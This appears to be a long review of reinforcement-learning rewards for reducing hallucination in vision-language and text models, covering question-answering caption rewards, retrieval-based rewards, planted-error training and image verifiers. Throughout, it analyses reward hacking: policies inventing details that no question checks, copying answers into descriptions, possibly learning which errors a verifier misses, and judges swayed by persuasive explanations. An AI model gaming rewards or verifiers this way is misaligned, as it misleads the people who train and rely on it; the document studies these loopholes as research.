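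This test also has the same form as the reward. A more independent test trained new vision-language models on the captions. With one million images from the ShareGPT4V collection, a new model averaged 58.7 on twelve benchmarks after training on CapRL's captions and 56.7 after training on the original ones. CapRL's captions evidently contain more useful information, but none of these results measure how many of their statements are false.

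### Details that no question asks about

Suppose the kitchen photograph comes with three questions, each with four options: what is on the counter, what furniture there is, and which animal is in the room. If the text-only model guesses at random when the caption doesn't contain the answer, the expected rewards are:

| Caption names | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Kettle, chairs, cat | 1 |
| Kettle, chairs, cat, toaster | 1 |
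| Kettle, chairs | 0.75 |
| Kettle, chairs, toaster | 0.75 |
| Kettle, chairs, dog | 0.67 |

The policy now gets a higher reward for mentioning the cat if there is a question about it. The toaster doesn't lower the reward because no question is about it. Calling the cat a dog results in only slightly less reward than leaving the animal out.

If a question covers a detail that the description omits, the policy earns about 0.25 on that question, while stating the detail with chance $p$ of being right earns about $p$. The policy therefore gains by stating anything that is more than 25% likely to be true. Since it isn't given the questions in advance, its best strategy is to state as many such details as it can.

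CapRL's captions fit this prediction. Ye, Saveris and colleagues found that the captions' average length had grown from 131 to 403. CapRL gained 12.6 points on CaptionQA and 5.3 on DCScore but lost 16.6 in CapArena's paired comparisons. The researchers attribute the loss to excessive length and poorer fluency, so the loss is weak evidence about hallucination.

The loss also depends on the set-up. In *CCCaption*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran CapArena with Qwen3-VL-32B as the judge and found that CapRL raised the same starting model's score from −6.9 to 17.6.

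Tang and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence of hacking. When they trained with a question-answering reward, the reward kept rising while the captions became markedly less correct in the later stages. They suggest that the policy had learned to answer the questions while inventing details that no question covered. Their own method uses questions from four different models, about ten per image, and adds a second reward based on a judge that checks each claim in the caption against the image. This penalizes invented details such as the toaster, but it also brings back the judge that CapRL had avoided.

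### Extending the method to video

In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a captioner on images and then on short videos. Some of the video questions ask when something happens, such as when a man first opens a blue door. A program also rewards captions if their timestamps are in order and no event ends before it begins, but only the questions test whether the times are right.

The reward for length stays at its maximum up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072. Without it, more than 30% of the captions were cut off at the length limit. Because the threshold is so high, the reward prevents excessively long captions but gives a policy no incentive to shorten a caption of a few hundred tokens.

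When a text-only model answered video questions from the captions, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 47.5, compared with 41.2 before training and 46.0 for the 235B model in the same family. Two captioning benchmarks that report precision and recall separately show what this cost:

| Benchmark | Recall, before | Recall, after | Precision, before | Precision, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
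| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision partly to true details that the references lack, and acknowledge that longer captions also bring occasional hallucinations. Missing details are a less convincing explanation for Dream-1K, where they had Gemini-3-Flash write denser references and relaxed the matching to allow plausible details that the original references lacked. The share of statements that didn't pass still rose from 10.6% to 17.7%.

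The trade-off was milder on images, where a factuality score for the 3B model rose from 79.3 to 80.5 and coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7. But as with SCAPO, if captions contain more statements, the number of false statements per caption can rise even when the error rate is stable.

*Towards Comprehensive Video Captioning via Hierarchical Multi-Dimensional Verifiable Rewards* (2026) presents MVRCap, which adds an explicit penalty for false statements. It uses 205,000 open-ended questions about 5,000 videos, covering six topics that include actions, the order of events and camera movement. A judge that reads only the caption decides whether it answers each question correctly, and the reward averages the scores by topic so that a topic with many questions doesn't dominate. The same judge compares the caption with a reference caption and lowers the reward for invented objects, wrong actions and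 events in the wrong order. A third term in the reward penalises excessive length.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 4,000 captions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, then removed the rewards one at a time. VDC and CAPability are benchmarks for video captions.

| Rewards | VDC accuracy | CAPability F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 45.2 | 50.5 |
| Factuality and length | 47.1 | 52.9 |
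| Questions and length | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| Questions and factuality | 48.7 | 54.5 |
| All three | 49.7 | 55.2 |

The factuality check contributed almost as much as the questions, which suggests that the questions alone are not enough. However, the judge isn't given the video, so it can't distinguish invented details from true ones that the reference leaves out.

### Testing the caption in other ways

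In CapRL the policy has to prepare for any question. *Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a caption as a step towards answering one particular question. The policy plans where to look, describes the relevant parts of the image, reasons and then answers. A separate language model gets only the question and the description, and the policy earns an extra reward if that model answers correctly. This is meant to stop the policy from misreading the image at the start and reasoning from the mistake.

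They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured hallucination with POPE for images and VideoHallucer for videos. The full method also selects training examples of medium difficulty and adds a loss that reduces interference between examples.

| Training | VideoHallucer | POPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 |
| Full method without the description step | 47.6 | 85.2 |
| Full method without the reward for descriptions | 48.6 | 86.6 |
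| Full method | 50.8 | 88.7 |

The reward for descriptions raised scores by about two points on each test. Removing the loss against interference lowered them by about as much, so this reward explains only part of the improvement. Ordinary GRPO made hallucination slightly worse here, but Hu and colleagues saw POPE scores improve with the same model, so the effect may depend on the training data.

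This reward has a loophole that CapRL's doesn't. The policy is given the question, so it can write its final answer into the description. The second model then only has to copy that answer, and the extra reward no longer tests whether the description is accurate.

Both methods need good questions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *LineupRL* that current models understand line charts of data over time too poorly to write good questions about them. In their method, the policy describes a chart, and a text-only model uses the description to pick the chart's data from four lists of numbers. The three wrong lists are real data with an average, spread, minimum and maximum similar to the right list's, so a vague description doesn't help. When the researchers instead made the wrong lists by rearranging the right one, the text-only model picked correctly 72.5% of the time without a description.

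A 3B model trained this way wrote better descriptions than a 72B model in tests that included reconstructing the data from the descriptions. A false value can lower the reward only if it fits a wrong list better than the right one. If the test used photographs of kitchens, an invented toaster could lower the reward only if one of the other kitchens had a toaster.

### Finding a planted error

*ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to find errors in image descriptions instead of writing descriptions itself. It starts from detailed captions written by people, which average 196 words. GPT-4 changes one detail in each caption to something plausible and visually similar, so "two chairs" might become "three chairs". The policy sees the image and the altered caption and has to quote the wrong words. A match earns a reward of 0.9, and the correct format earns another 0.1. The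 training set has 875,000 altered captions.

The researchers know which words GPT-4 changed, so a program can check the answer exactly. They don't need a complete description of the image. If the annotator left out a cat, the task doesn't involve the cat. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed than in a multiple-choice question. In a caption with 40 details, a random choice is right 2.5% of the time.

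The answer key omits any mistakes the annotator made, so a policy that quotes one of them instead of the planted error gets no credit for a correct observation. Some planted errors may also be detectable without the image. For example, if GPT-4 changes "cat" to "dog" but a later sentence mentions purring, the policy could find the error from the text alone.

The matching rule is also lenient, since it lets the policy copy extra words around the altered ones. Taken literally, the rule would give full marks for quoting the entire caption. The policy doesn't seem to have relied on this, because the 7B model also improved from 21.9% to 35.6% on a separate test that requires an exact match.

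To find out whether the skill carries over to the models' own descriptions, Wang and colleagues had them describe 500 MSCOCO photographs before and after training:

| Model | Captions with an invented object, before | After | Objects invented, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0% | 25.2% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 26.4% | 21.0% | 4.8% | 3.9% |

The benefit carries over to captioning, but it is modest. After training, the smaller model invented an object in 14 fewer captions and the larger one in 27 fewer. Ratings on MMHal-Bench rose only slightly, from 3.74 to 3.77 for the smaller model and from 3.82 to 3.91 for the larger, out of 6. Wang and colleagues don't report coverage, meaning how much of each image the captions describe, so the models may have invented fewer objects partly because they described less.

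It is also unclear whether better error-finding caused the improvement. The 72B model's own descriptions improved more than the 7B model's, but its accuracy at finding planted errors rose only from 42.4% to 43.0%. If the skill transferred directly, the 7B model's descriptions should have improved more.

The training also made both models worse at finding some types of error. The 7B model's accuracy on wrong colours rose from 24% to 46%, but its accuracy on misquoted text fell from 46% to 22%. The 72B model's accuracy fell from 54% to 25% on misquoted text and from 28% to 17% on spatial relations. Wang and colleagues attribute the declines to an imbalance in the training data, which more varied alterations might correct. Misquoted text and wrong relations made up about a quarter of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors in the annotations by Wada and colleagues. If the trained models made more of these errors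 in their own descriptions, CHAIR would not detect the increase.

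## Can retrieved documents replace the reference answer?

CapRL, ViCrit and similar methods still need an answer key for every image. For claims about the world, such as where a species lives or who designed a building, the evidence often already exists in documents. A retrieval reward finds those documents and has a model compare them with the policy's answer. (RE-ALIGN also uses retrieval, but to find similar pictures from which to write plausible errors.) The procedure has four steps:

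1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A search finds passages related to the answer.
3. A verifier, usually another language model, reads the answer and the passages and looks for support or contradictions.
4. A program turns the verdict into a number, which serves as the reward.

Researchers have developed these rewards almost entirely for text-only models.

### Zero for a single contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, introduced Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and retrieved passages $C(x,y)$, the reward is

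$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the verifier finds no contradiction between } (x,y) \text{ and } C(x,y)\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The paper also describes an answer as correct only if the evidence supports all of it, but the verifier is instructed to give a 1 to an answer with information that the passages lack, as long as nothing in the answer contradicts them. An invented detail therefore doesn't lower the score if the passages don't cover it. Such a detail is still a hallucination under the definition in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, which includes claims that nobody can verify.

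The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched the web using the response already in the dataset, stored up to ten pages for each prompt, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight stored passages that best match the new answer, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against them in one pass. The reference answer therefore still determines which pages the verifier can use, although it isn't used to grade the new answer directly.

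### Why correct answers survive

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer. This puts the earlier confidence threshold for abstaining at 100%, so the reward alone gives the policy no incentive to answer any question.

The KL penalty gives the model a reason to answer instead of always abstaining. The best policy reweights the starting model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, so correct answers and abstentions keep their original ratio to each other while wrong answers almost disappear. Suppose the starting model names the right architect in 30% of its samples, names the wrong one in 60%, and abstains in 10%. The best policy then names the right architect about 75% of the time and abstains about 25%. If the starting model never names the right architect, the best policy almost always abstains.

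Actual training only approximates this, and the result depends on the penalty strength $\beta$. In an ablation with $\beta=0.001$, the policy wrote short, uninformative answers that rarely contradicted anything. With $\beta=0.003$, the answers stayed informative.

### What Binary RAR changed

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards. The table shows the share of claims in long answers that the evidence didn't support, the share of short questions answered wrongly, and two measures of general ability. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the quality of answers to everyday requests.

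| Training | Unsupported claims | Wrong short answers | Average of ten ability tests | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore (share of supported claims) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR reduced hallucination the most and left general ability about the same. The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any ability test, which may partly explain the stability.

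In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model therefore removed mostly false claims. This test counted any unsupported claim as an error, which is stricter than the training reward. If the model had just replaced checkable errors with uncheckable ones, the number of errors would not have fallen so far.

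The short questions came from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The paper's figures imply these shares:

| Test | Right, before | After | Wrong, before | After | Abstained, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 20.4% | 18.0% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 8.4% | 55.2% |
| GPQA | 48.8% | 44.2% | 50.0% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

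Most of the abstentions replaced wrong answers. The abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers", but these figures are percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. When the researchers told the trained model to guess, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training on both tests, so it could still give the answers it had withheld.

### Paying for each supported claim

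VeriScore, the main alternative, splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and has a language model decide whether the results support it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned it into a reward. If the answer makes $T$ claims and $F$ of them have support, the reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the judge prefers the answer to the starting model's}\}.$$

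The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. Adding 1 to the denominator avoids division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. An answer with only one claim scores 0.5 for precision if that claim is supported, while an answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.9.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations. A win rate below 50% means that a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the starting model's answers.

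| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

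Rewarding precision and detail together gave the best factual scores but the worst answers, because the policy learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes gave his profession, wrote that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Binary RAR has the opposite weakness, since it favors answers with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with three claims gets an average reward of 0.86 and one with ten claims gets 0.60. Adding a claim can lower the expected reward but never raise it, so only the KL penalty keeps the policy from making very few claims. Adding true but irrelevant facts can raise the score of an answer that contains an error under VeriScore's precision term, but not under Binary RAR.

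The comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues may exaggerate the difference in answer quality, because their VeriScore baseline appears to have lacked the relevance term that raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in the table above. However, they also tested a reward for the share of claims without a contradiction and a rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier, and both led to reward hacking. This suggests that the all-or-nothing rule itself helped.

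### An independent comparison

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used both rewards as baselines for their own method. The VeriScore reward included all three terms. They measured precision as before and calculated recall as the number of supported claims divided by the number expected for that kind of question, capped at 1. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

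| Model | Precision, before | VeriScore | Binary RAR | Recall, before | VeriScore | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

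The two rewards performed nearly equally, and neither reduced hallucination much. On the Llama models, the combined F1 score rose by about four to seven points, but only because the answers contained more supported claims, while precision stayed flat or fell.

This is hard to reconcile with the original results. For Qwen3-8B on biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues report that Binary RAR cut the share of unsupported claims from 76.2% to 45.8%. Luo and colleagues used the same reward, model and benchmark, but found that the share was 69.3% before training and 70.4% after. The two groups used different verifiers in their evaluations, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tuning is a more likely reason, since researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a baseline. Until someone finds the cause, the original results are evidence that Binary RAR can produce large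 gains, but not that developers should expect them.

Luo and colleagues got better results by using retrieval before training instead of as a reward. They checked each step of a model's reasoning against search results and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer using only the reliable steps. Fine-tuning on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points on all five models, but recall fell by about six points on the two smaller Qwen models.

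### Missing pages, wrong pages and cost

When the search finds nothing relevant, binary RAR gives every answer a 1, which wastes the prompt. VeriScore instead counts true claims as unsupported, so training discourages the policy from stating them. Dropping prompts with fewer than three retrieved pages avoids some wasted effort, but it also removes obscure subjects, on which models probably hallucinate most.

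A wrong page harms Binary RAR more than VeriScore. If one of the eight passages is out of date or concerns another person with the same name, the verifier may find a contradiction and give a completely correct answer a reward of 0. With VeriScore, the same page might affect only one claim in twenty.

Checking claims one by one also takes a lot of computation and time. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens per answer for VeriScore. A group of eight rollouts would need about 260 searches and 2.7 million input tokens. The steps took 235 seconds per answer when run one after another and 11 seconds when run in parallel. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues got a similar check below 5 seconds, but they set aside 32 H100 GPUs for it, as many as they used to update the policy.

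Binary RAR processes two to four times as many answers as VeriScore with the same hardware because it stores pages in advance and reads each answer once. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* avoids searches during training by using checklists and reward models prepared beforehand. Computing its reward took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore, an older measure similar to VeriScore. The preparation took 20 hours, but developers can reuse the results in later runs.

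### What documents can check about a photograph

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model recognises a pale tussock moth in a photograph but says it is native to the East Coast of North America. Any field guide would show that the species is native to Asia and Europe. But if the moth were sitting on a white wall and the model also described the wall as red brick, no document about the species could reveal that mistake.

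The table shows how the two kinds of reward would treat different answers, assuming the passages cover the moth's range but not this photograph. For simplicity, the last column is just the share of supported claims.

| Answer | All true? | Binary RAR | Share of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pale tussock moth, native to North America, on red bricks | No | 0 | 0 |
| A pale tussock moth, native to Asia and Europe, on red bricks | No | 1 | 1/3 |
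| A pale tussock moth, native to Asia and Europe, on a white wall | Yes | 1 | 1/3 |
| "Pale tussock moths are native to Asia and Europe." | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Both rewards correct the range, but neither distinguishes the white wall from the red bricks. Binary RAR doesn't penalise invented details of the picture. A reward for supported claims penalises every detail of the picture, true or false, so the policy scores highest by not describing the picture at all.

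Naming the moth is also a claim about the picture, and a wrong name can lead the search to the wrong pages. In another of Vo and colleagues' examples, a model mistakes the Mukden Palace, in Shenyang, for the Forbidden City and places it in Beijing. A search using this answer would find pages confirming that the Forbidden City is in Beijing, and the answer would get a full score. Someone would have to label the photograph before pages about the Mukden Palace could be stored for it. Even then, a page that places the Mukden Palace in Shenyang doesn't contradict a sentence about the Forbidden City.

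Such confusions are common enough to matter. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that Pixtral-12B, an open vision-language model, failed to identify the subject of about 24% of images. Some of these failures were only differences in wording, and completely unrelated answers were rare. Others were near misses, such as mistaking the liner SS Monterey for the RMS Mauretania. A search based on that answer would readily find real documents about the wrong ship. Searching with the image instead of the answer can also fail, because irrelevant parts of the picture can dominate the results (*Vision-DeepResearch*, 2026).

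Vo and colleagues measured how often each kind of failure occurs in four vision-language models. They asked about famous subjects, such as landmarks and paintings, and about plant and animal species, and excluded questions that any of the models could answer without the image.

| Outcome | Famous subjects | Species |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't reliably recognise the subject | 9–23% | 6–26% |
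| It recognises the subject but answers correctly only when the question names it | 14–21% | 13–21% |
| It recognises the subject but fails even when the question names it | 37–38% | 51–64% |

Most failures therefore concerned facts, which can be checked against retrieved documents. But if the model never learned a fact, a reward can at best teach it to abstain, as Binary RAR did on PopQA.

Documents help far more when the model can read them while answering than when they are used only to compute the training reward. Luo and colleagues report that retrieved documents raised the F1 score of text-only Qwen3-8B on biographies from 39.9 to 84.4, while training with Binary RAR left it at 40.1. When Vo and colleagues had GPT-5 supply the information a vision-language model seemed to lack, such as the subject's name or a relevant fact, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points.

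### Multimodal systems that search

Most multimodal work on retrieval follows this second route. The policy learns to search, and the reward still comes from a reference:

- In *OpenSearch-VL* (2026), GPT-4o checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the policy's report and gives 1 or 0. This accuracy reward doesn't penalise false statements elsewhere in the report.
- *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) also has a judge compare the response with a known answer. The judge must reject extra details that are false, but it has to mark refusals as wrong, so the policy loses nothing by guessing.
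- *WikiSeeker* (2026) uses GRPO to train a vision-language model to write better search queries. The reward ranges from 4 down to 0.1, depending on how high the right entry appears in the results. This addresses misidentified images directly, but it requires knowing the right entry and doesn't grade the final answer.
- In *VisRAG2.0* (2025), the policy reads several retrieved images and notes the evidence in each. The reward measures word overlap with reference evidence and a reference answer. If the images don't contain enough information, the reference answer is "insufficient to answer", so the policy gets credit for abstaining in those cases.

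*MedFact-R1* (2025) trains a medical vision-language model with what it calls a fact reward. This reward checks whether the answer contains concepts that GPT-4 listed for the question, and it doesn't consult any documents. *KnowRL* (2025) rewards text-only models for verified facts and names vision-language models as future work. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) reviews work on search agents that handle images and notes that it mainly studies whether an agent completes its task or learns to use its tools. The evidence that retrieval can replace a reference in the reward therefore comes mainly from text.

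*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) sets 140 research tasks that combine images and text. It scores separately whether a report's claims match the sources it cites and whether the text agrees with the images. Across 28 models and agents, good writing didn't guarantee faithful use of evidence, and agreement with the images remained a major weakness.

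## Can a model that checks the image replace the reference answer?

An image verifier is a model that takes an image and an answer and decides whether the answer is true. It can check details that documents can't settle, such as whether the wall behind the moth is white. With an accurate verifier, developers could compute a reward for any photograph without a caption, an object list or an answer key. But a verifier can misread an image just as the policy can, and the first reward models for vision-language models already had this weakness.

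Researchers have used object detectors, general-purpose vision-language judges, models trained to find errors, and the policy itself as verifiers. A verifier can supply a training reward, or it can correct answers without any training. Correction is easier because the model's parameters are fixed, so the model can't adapt to the verifier. During training, the same verifier scores thousands of the policy's answers, and the policy can learn which errors the verifier misses.

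### Asking a detector in four ways

Nguyen and colleagues used a detector's labels as a training reward, and suggest open-vocabulary detectors for objects outside that detector's fixed list. An open-vocabulary detector takes any phrase, such as "toaster", and returns the boxes in the image that match it best, each with a score. The score depends on how the phrase is worded, and a shiny patch of counter can sometimes get a high score for "toaster".

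Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, test the detector's verdict by asking for the same object in four ways: "toaster", "a photo of toaster", "an image containing toaster" and "toaster in the scene". If there is a toaster, all four phrases should lead to the same place. The final score is

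$$S=\sqrt{S_{\text{sem}}\cdot\rho\,u\,d}$$

where $S_{\text{sem}}$ is the average score of the four best boxes. A program groups the boxes that overlap by at least half. Then $\rho$ is the share of the four boxes in the largest group, $u$ is their average overlap, and $d$ measures how clearly each beats the second-best box for the same phrase. If no boxes overlap, $u$ is set to 1/4.

Suppose the kettle and the toaster both have an average score of 0.3 and a $d$ of 0.8. The four kettle boxes overlap by 90%, so $S=\sqrt{0.3\times1\times0.9\times0.8}=0.46$. The four toaster boxes lie in different corners of the kitchen, so $S=\sqrt{0.3\times0.25\times0.25\times0.8}=0.12$.

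Ren and colleagues used this score only to correct answers. For yes/no questions, it shifts the model's preference towards "yes" or "no". For descriptions, a program deletes objects whose score is too low. The table shows the effect on 500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Correction | Captions with an invented object | Objects invented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% |
| Deleting as many objects at random | 43.4% | 12.5% |
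| Average detector score only | 33.0% | 8.8% |
| Score and location together | 32.8% | 8.2% |

The random deletions show that the gain doesn't come just from shorter captions. Checking the locations added little to the average detector score but helped more on a hard set of yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 77.7% to 80.2% with a single phrase and to 82.0% with the full method.

The correction also removes real objects. The program rejected 464 objects, but only 373 of the 1,531 clear-cut ones were invented, so dozens of the deletions must have been wrong. This can happen when a kitchen has two chairs, because different phrases may lead to different chairs and make the evidence look scattered. The phrases can also agree on the wrong object. If the detector mistakes a bread bin for a toaster, all four phrases may lead to the bread bin.

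### A verifier that answers with boxes

*OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier for a related task, deciding whether a generated image matches its prompt. If the image doesn't match, the verifier also draws a box around the error.

The simplest way to train such a verifier is to reward correct verdicts. But when half of the pictures match, guessing is right half the time, and a correct "no" doesn't show that the verifier found the actual error. Also rewarding a correct explanation reduces the benefit of guessing. If the explanation is a sentence, another model has to compare it with a reference sentence, and the verifier may learn to exploit that model. If the explanation is a box drawn on the image, a program can compute its overlap with the correct box.

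Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B once with boxes as explanations and once with sentences. On ViVerBench, a benchmark for this task, the score rose from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and 0.670 with sentences. The main advantage of boxes was that they saved time, although the paper concludes that they beat text. Computing the reward took about a thousandth as long with boxes as with sentences, and each training step took 8.7 minutes instead of 11.1. The comparison has no Qwen3-VL model trained on verdicts alone, so it doesn't show how much either kind of explanation helped.

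In the version above, the verifier gets a reward for its box only if its verdict is right, so a verifier that wrongly accepts a picture learns nothing about where the error was. The final version, OmniVerifier-M1, separates the two tasks by training the verdict on all pictures and only the box on a second copy of the mismatched ones. This raised the score to 0.680. Accuracy on counting rose from 0.489 before training to 0.565, but accuracy on mazes fell from 0.420 to 0.380.

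OmniVerifier-M1 corrects pictures and doesn't train a policy. It marks the faulty region and writes an instruction such as "delete", then an image model edits the picture. This repeats for up to ten rounds. On WISE, a test of pictures that require world knowledge, the process raised GPT-Image-1.5's score from 0.83 to 0.88. With the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B as the verifier, the score reached 0.86. A similar verifier could check a caption against a photograph, but the paper doesn't test this.

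### Penalising the words that are wrong

Other trained verifiers do check text, including some that judge single sentences of X-ray reports. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a verifier called Perceval and used it both in training and to correct answers. They collected answers from Qwen2.5-VL, mostly to questions about small objects in large images, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the errors. Perceval learned to quote the exact words in an answer that contradict the image.

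The policy still gets its main reward from an answer key, so Perceval supplements the reference and doesn't replace it. If an answer has the GRPO advantage $A$, each token $t$ gets

$$A'_t=A-\alpha\,m_t\,|A|$$

where $m_t$ is 1 for words that Perceval quotes and 0 for the rest. In the earlier group with one right answer out of four, the right answer had an advantage of 1.73. With $\alpha=0.1$, a false description within that answer gets 1.56, so training still makes it more likely, just slightly less so than the words around it.

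On V\*, a test of finding small objects, the 3B policy answered 80.1% of the 191 questions correctly after ordinary GRPO and 83.3% with Perceval, a difference of six questions. The untrained model scored 60.7%, so most of the improvement came from GRPO itself. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.3 lowered the score to 78.5%, which Min and colleagues attribute to penalising harmless words inside the quoted passages.

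They also looked for reward hacking by tracking the share of answers that Perceval flagged during training. The share fell and then levelled off, and they argue that it would have kept falling if the policy had been deceiving Perceval. But a policy that had learned to make only the errors Perceval misses could produce the same curve, and only a different evaluator could distinguish that from a real improvement.

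To correct an answer, a program cuts it off just before the first error and lets the policy continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, the trained 3B model scored 89.5% on V\* this way, compared with 85.9% using the most common of 16 answers.

### When the policy checks itself

A model can sometimes recognise an error it has just made, as LLaVA did with the invented clock. Zhang, Bai and colleagues use this ability in a method called PSRD (*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, 2026). They had LLaVA-1.5-7B judge phrases from its own descriptions, then trained a much smaller image-text model to reproduce those judgments. When a phrase scores too low during writing, the program tries starting it with other words and, if necessary, makes words that don't depend on the image less likely.

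The share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 20.1%, while coverage fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. The newer LLaVA-NeXT had a similar improvement but a larger drop in coverage, from 55.8% to 45.3%. Despite its name, the "self-reward" only guides the choice of words and does not train the policy. *IRIS* uses a policy's own preferences for training, but neither method has an independent check on objects that the model misreads.

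### How well can current models find errors?

*ClaimDiff-RL* and several other methods for descriptions use a general-purpose model as the verifier. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models locate errors in long captions. Gemini 3 Pro described 1,000 screenshots, nature photographs, charts, film frames and posters in about 200 words each. People corrected the captions, which contained 1.7 errors on average, and the words they changed became the answer key.

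The models had to copy each caption and mark the wrong words. The researchers also had one model insert errors into the corrected captions, and kept only the errors that another model failed to find without seeing the image. The scores below are F1 for individual words, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Real errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.12 | 0.66 |
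| Seed2.0-pro | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Even the best model marked only 16% of the wrong words, and only 15% of the words it marked were wrong. Misquoted text was the easiest error to find. Gemini 3 Pro found 40% of misquoted words, but most models found less than 15% of wrong spatial relations, the most common type of error.

This task is harder than the one a reward requires, because a judge that checks one claim at a time doesn't have to search 200 words or mark exact boundaries. A reference caption also narrows the search, which is one reason *ClaimDiff-RL* uses one. Models released since this test may do better. Still, the gap between the two columns suggests that methods such as ViCrit, which train on planted errors, may be less effective on real ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that real errors are harder to spot because they are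 entangled with the rest of the caption.

Judging a single answer is also difficult without a reference. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 judges an image, a question and one proposed answer. The wrong answers were real mistakes by GPT-5.4 mini on questions that the larger GPT-5.4 could solve. The researchers then added a short justification or the reasoning behind the answer.

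| What the judge reads | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Answer and justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Answer and reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |

Explanations made the judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell them apart. In the table, the judges accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 19 percentage points without an explanation and by 17 points with a justification. A perfect judge would have a gap of 100 points.

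In GRPO, a checker that is equally lenient toward every rollout does little harm, because the reward is relative to the group's average. But if wrong answers pass more often when their explanations are persuasive, training will reinforce persuasive writing. Cai and colleagues didn't train a policy, so they didn't test whether this happens.

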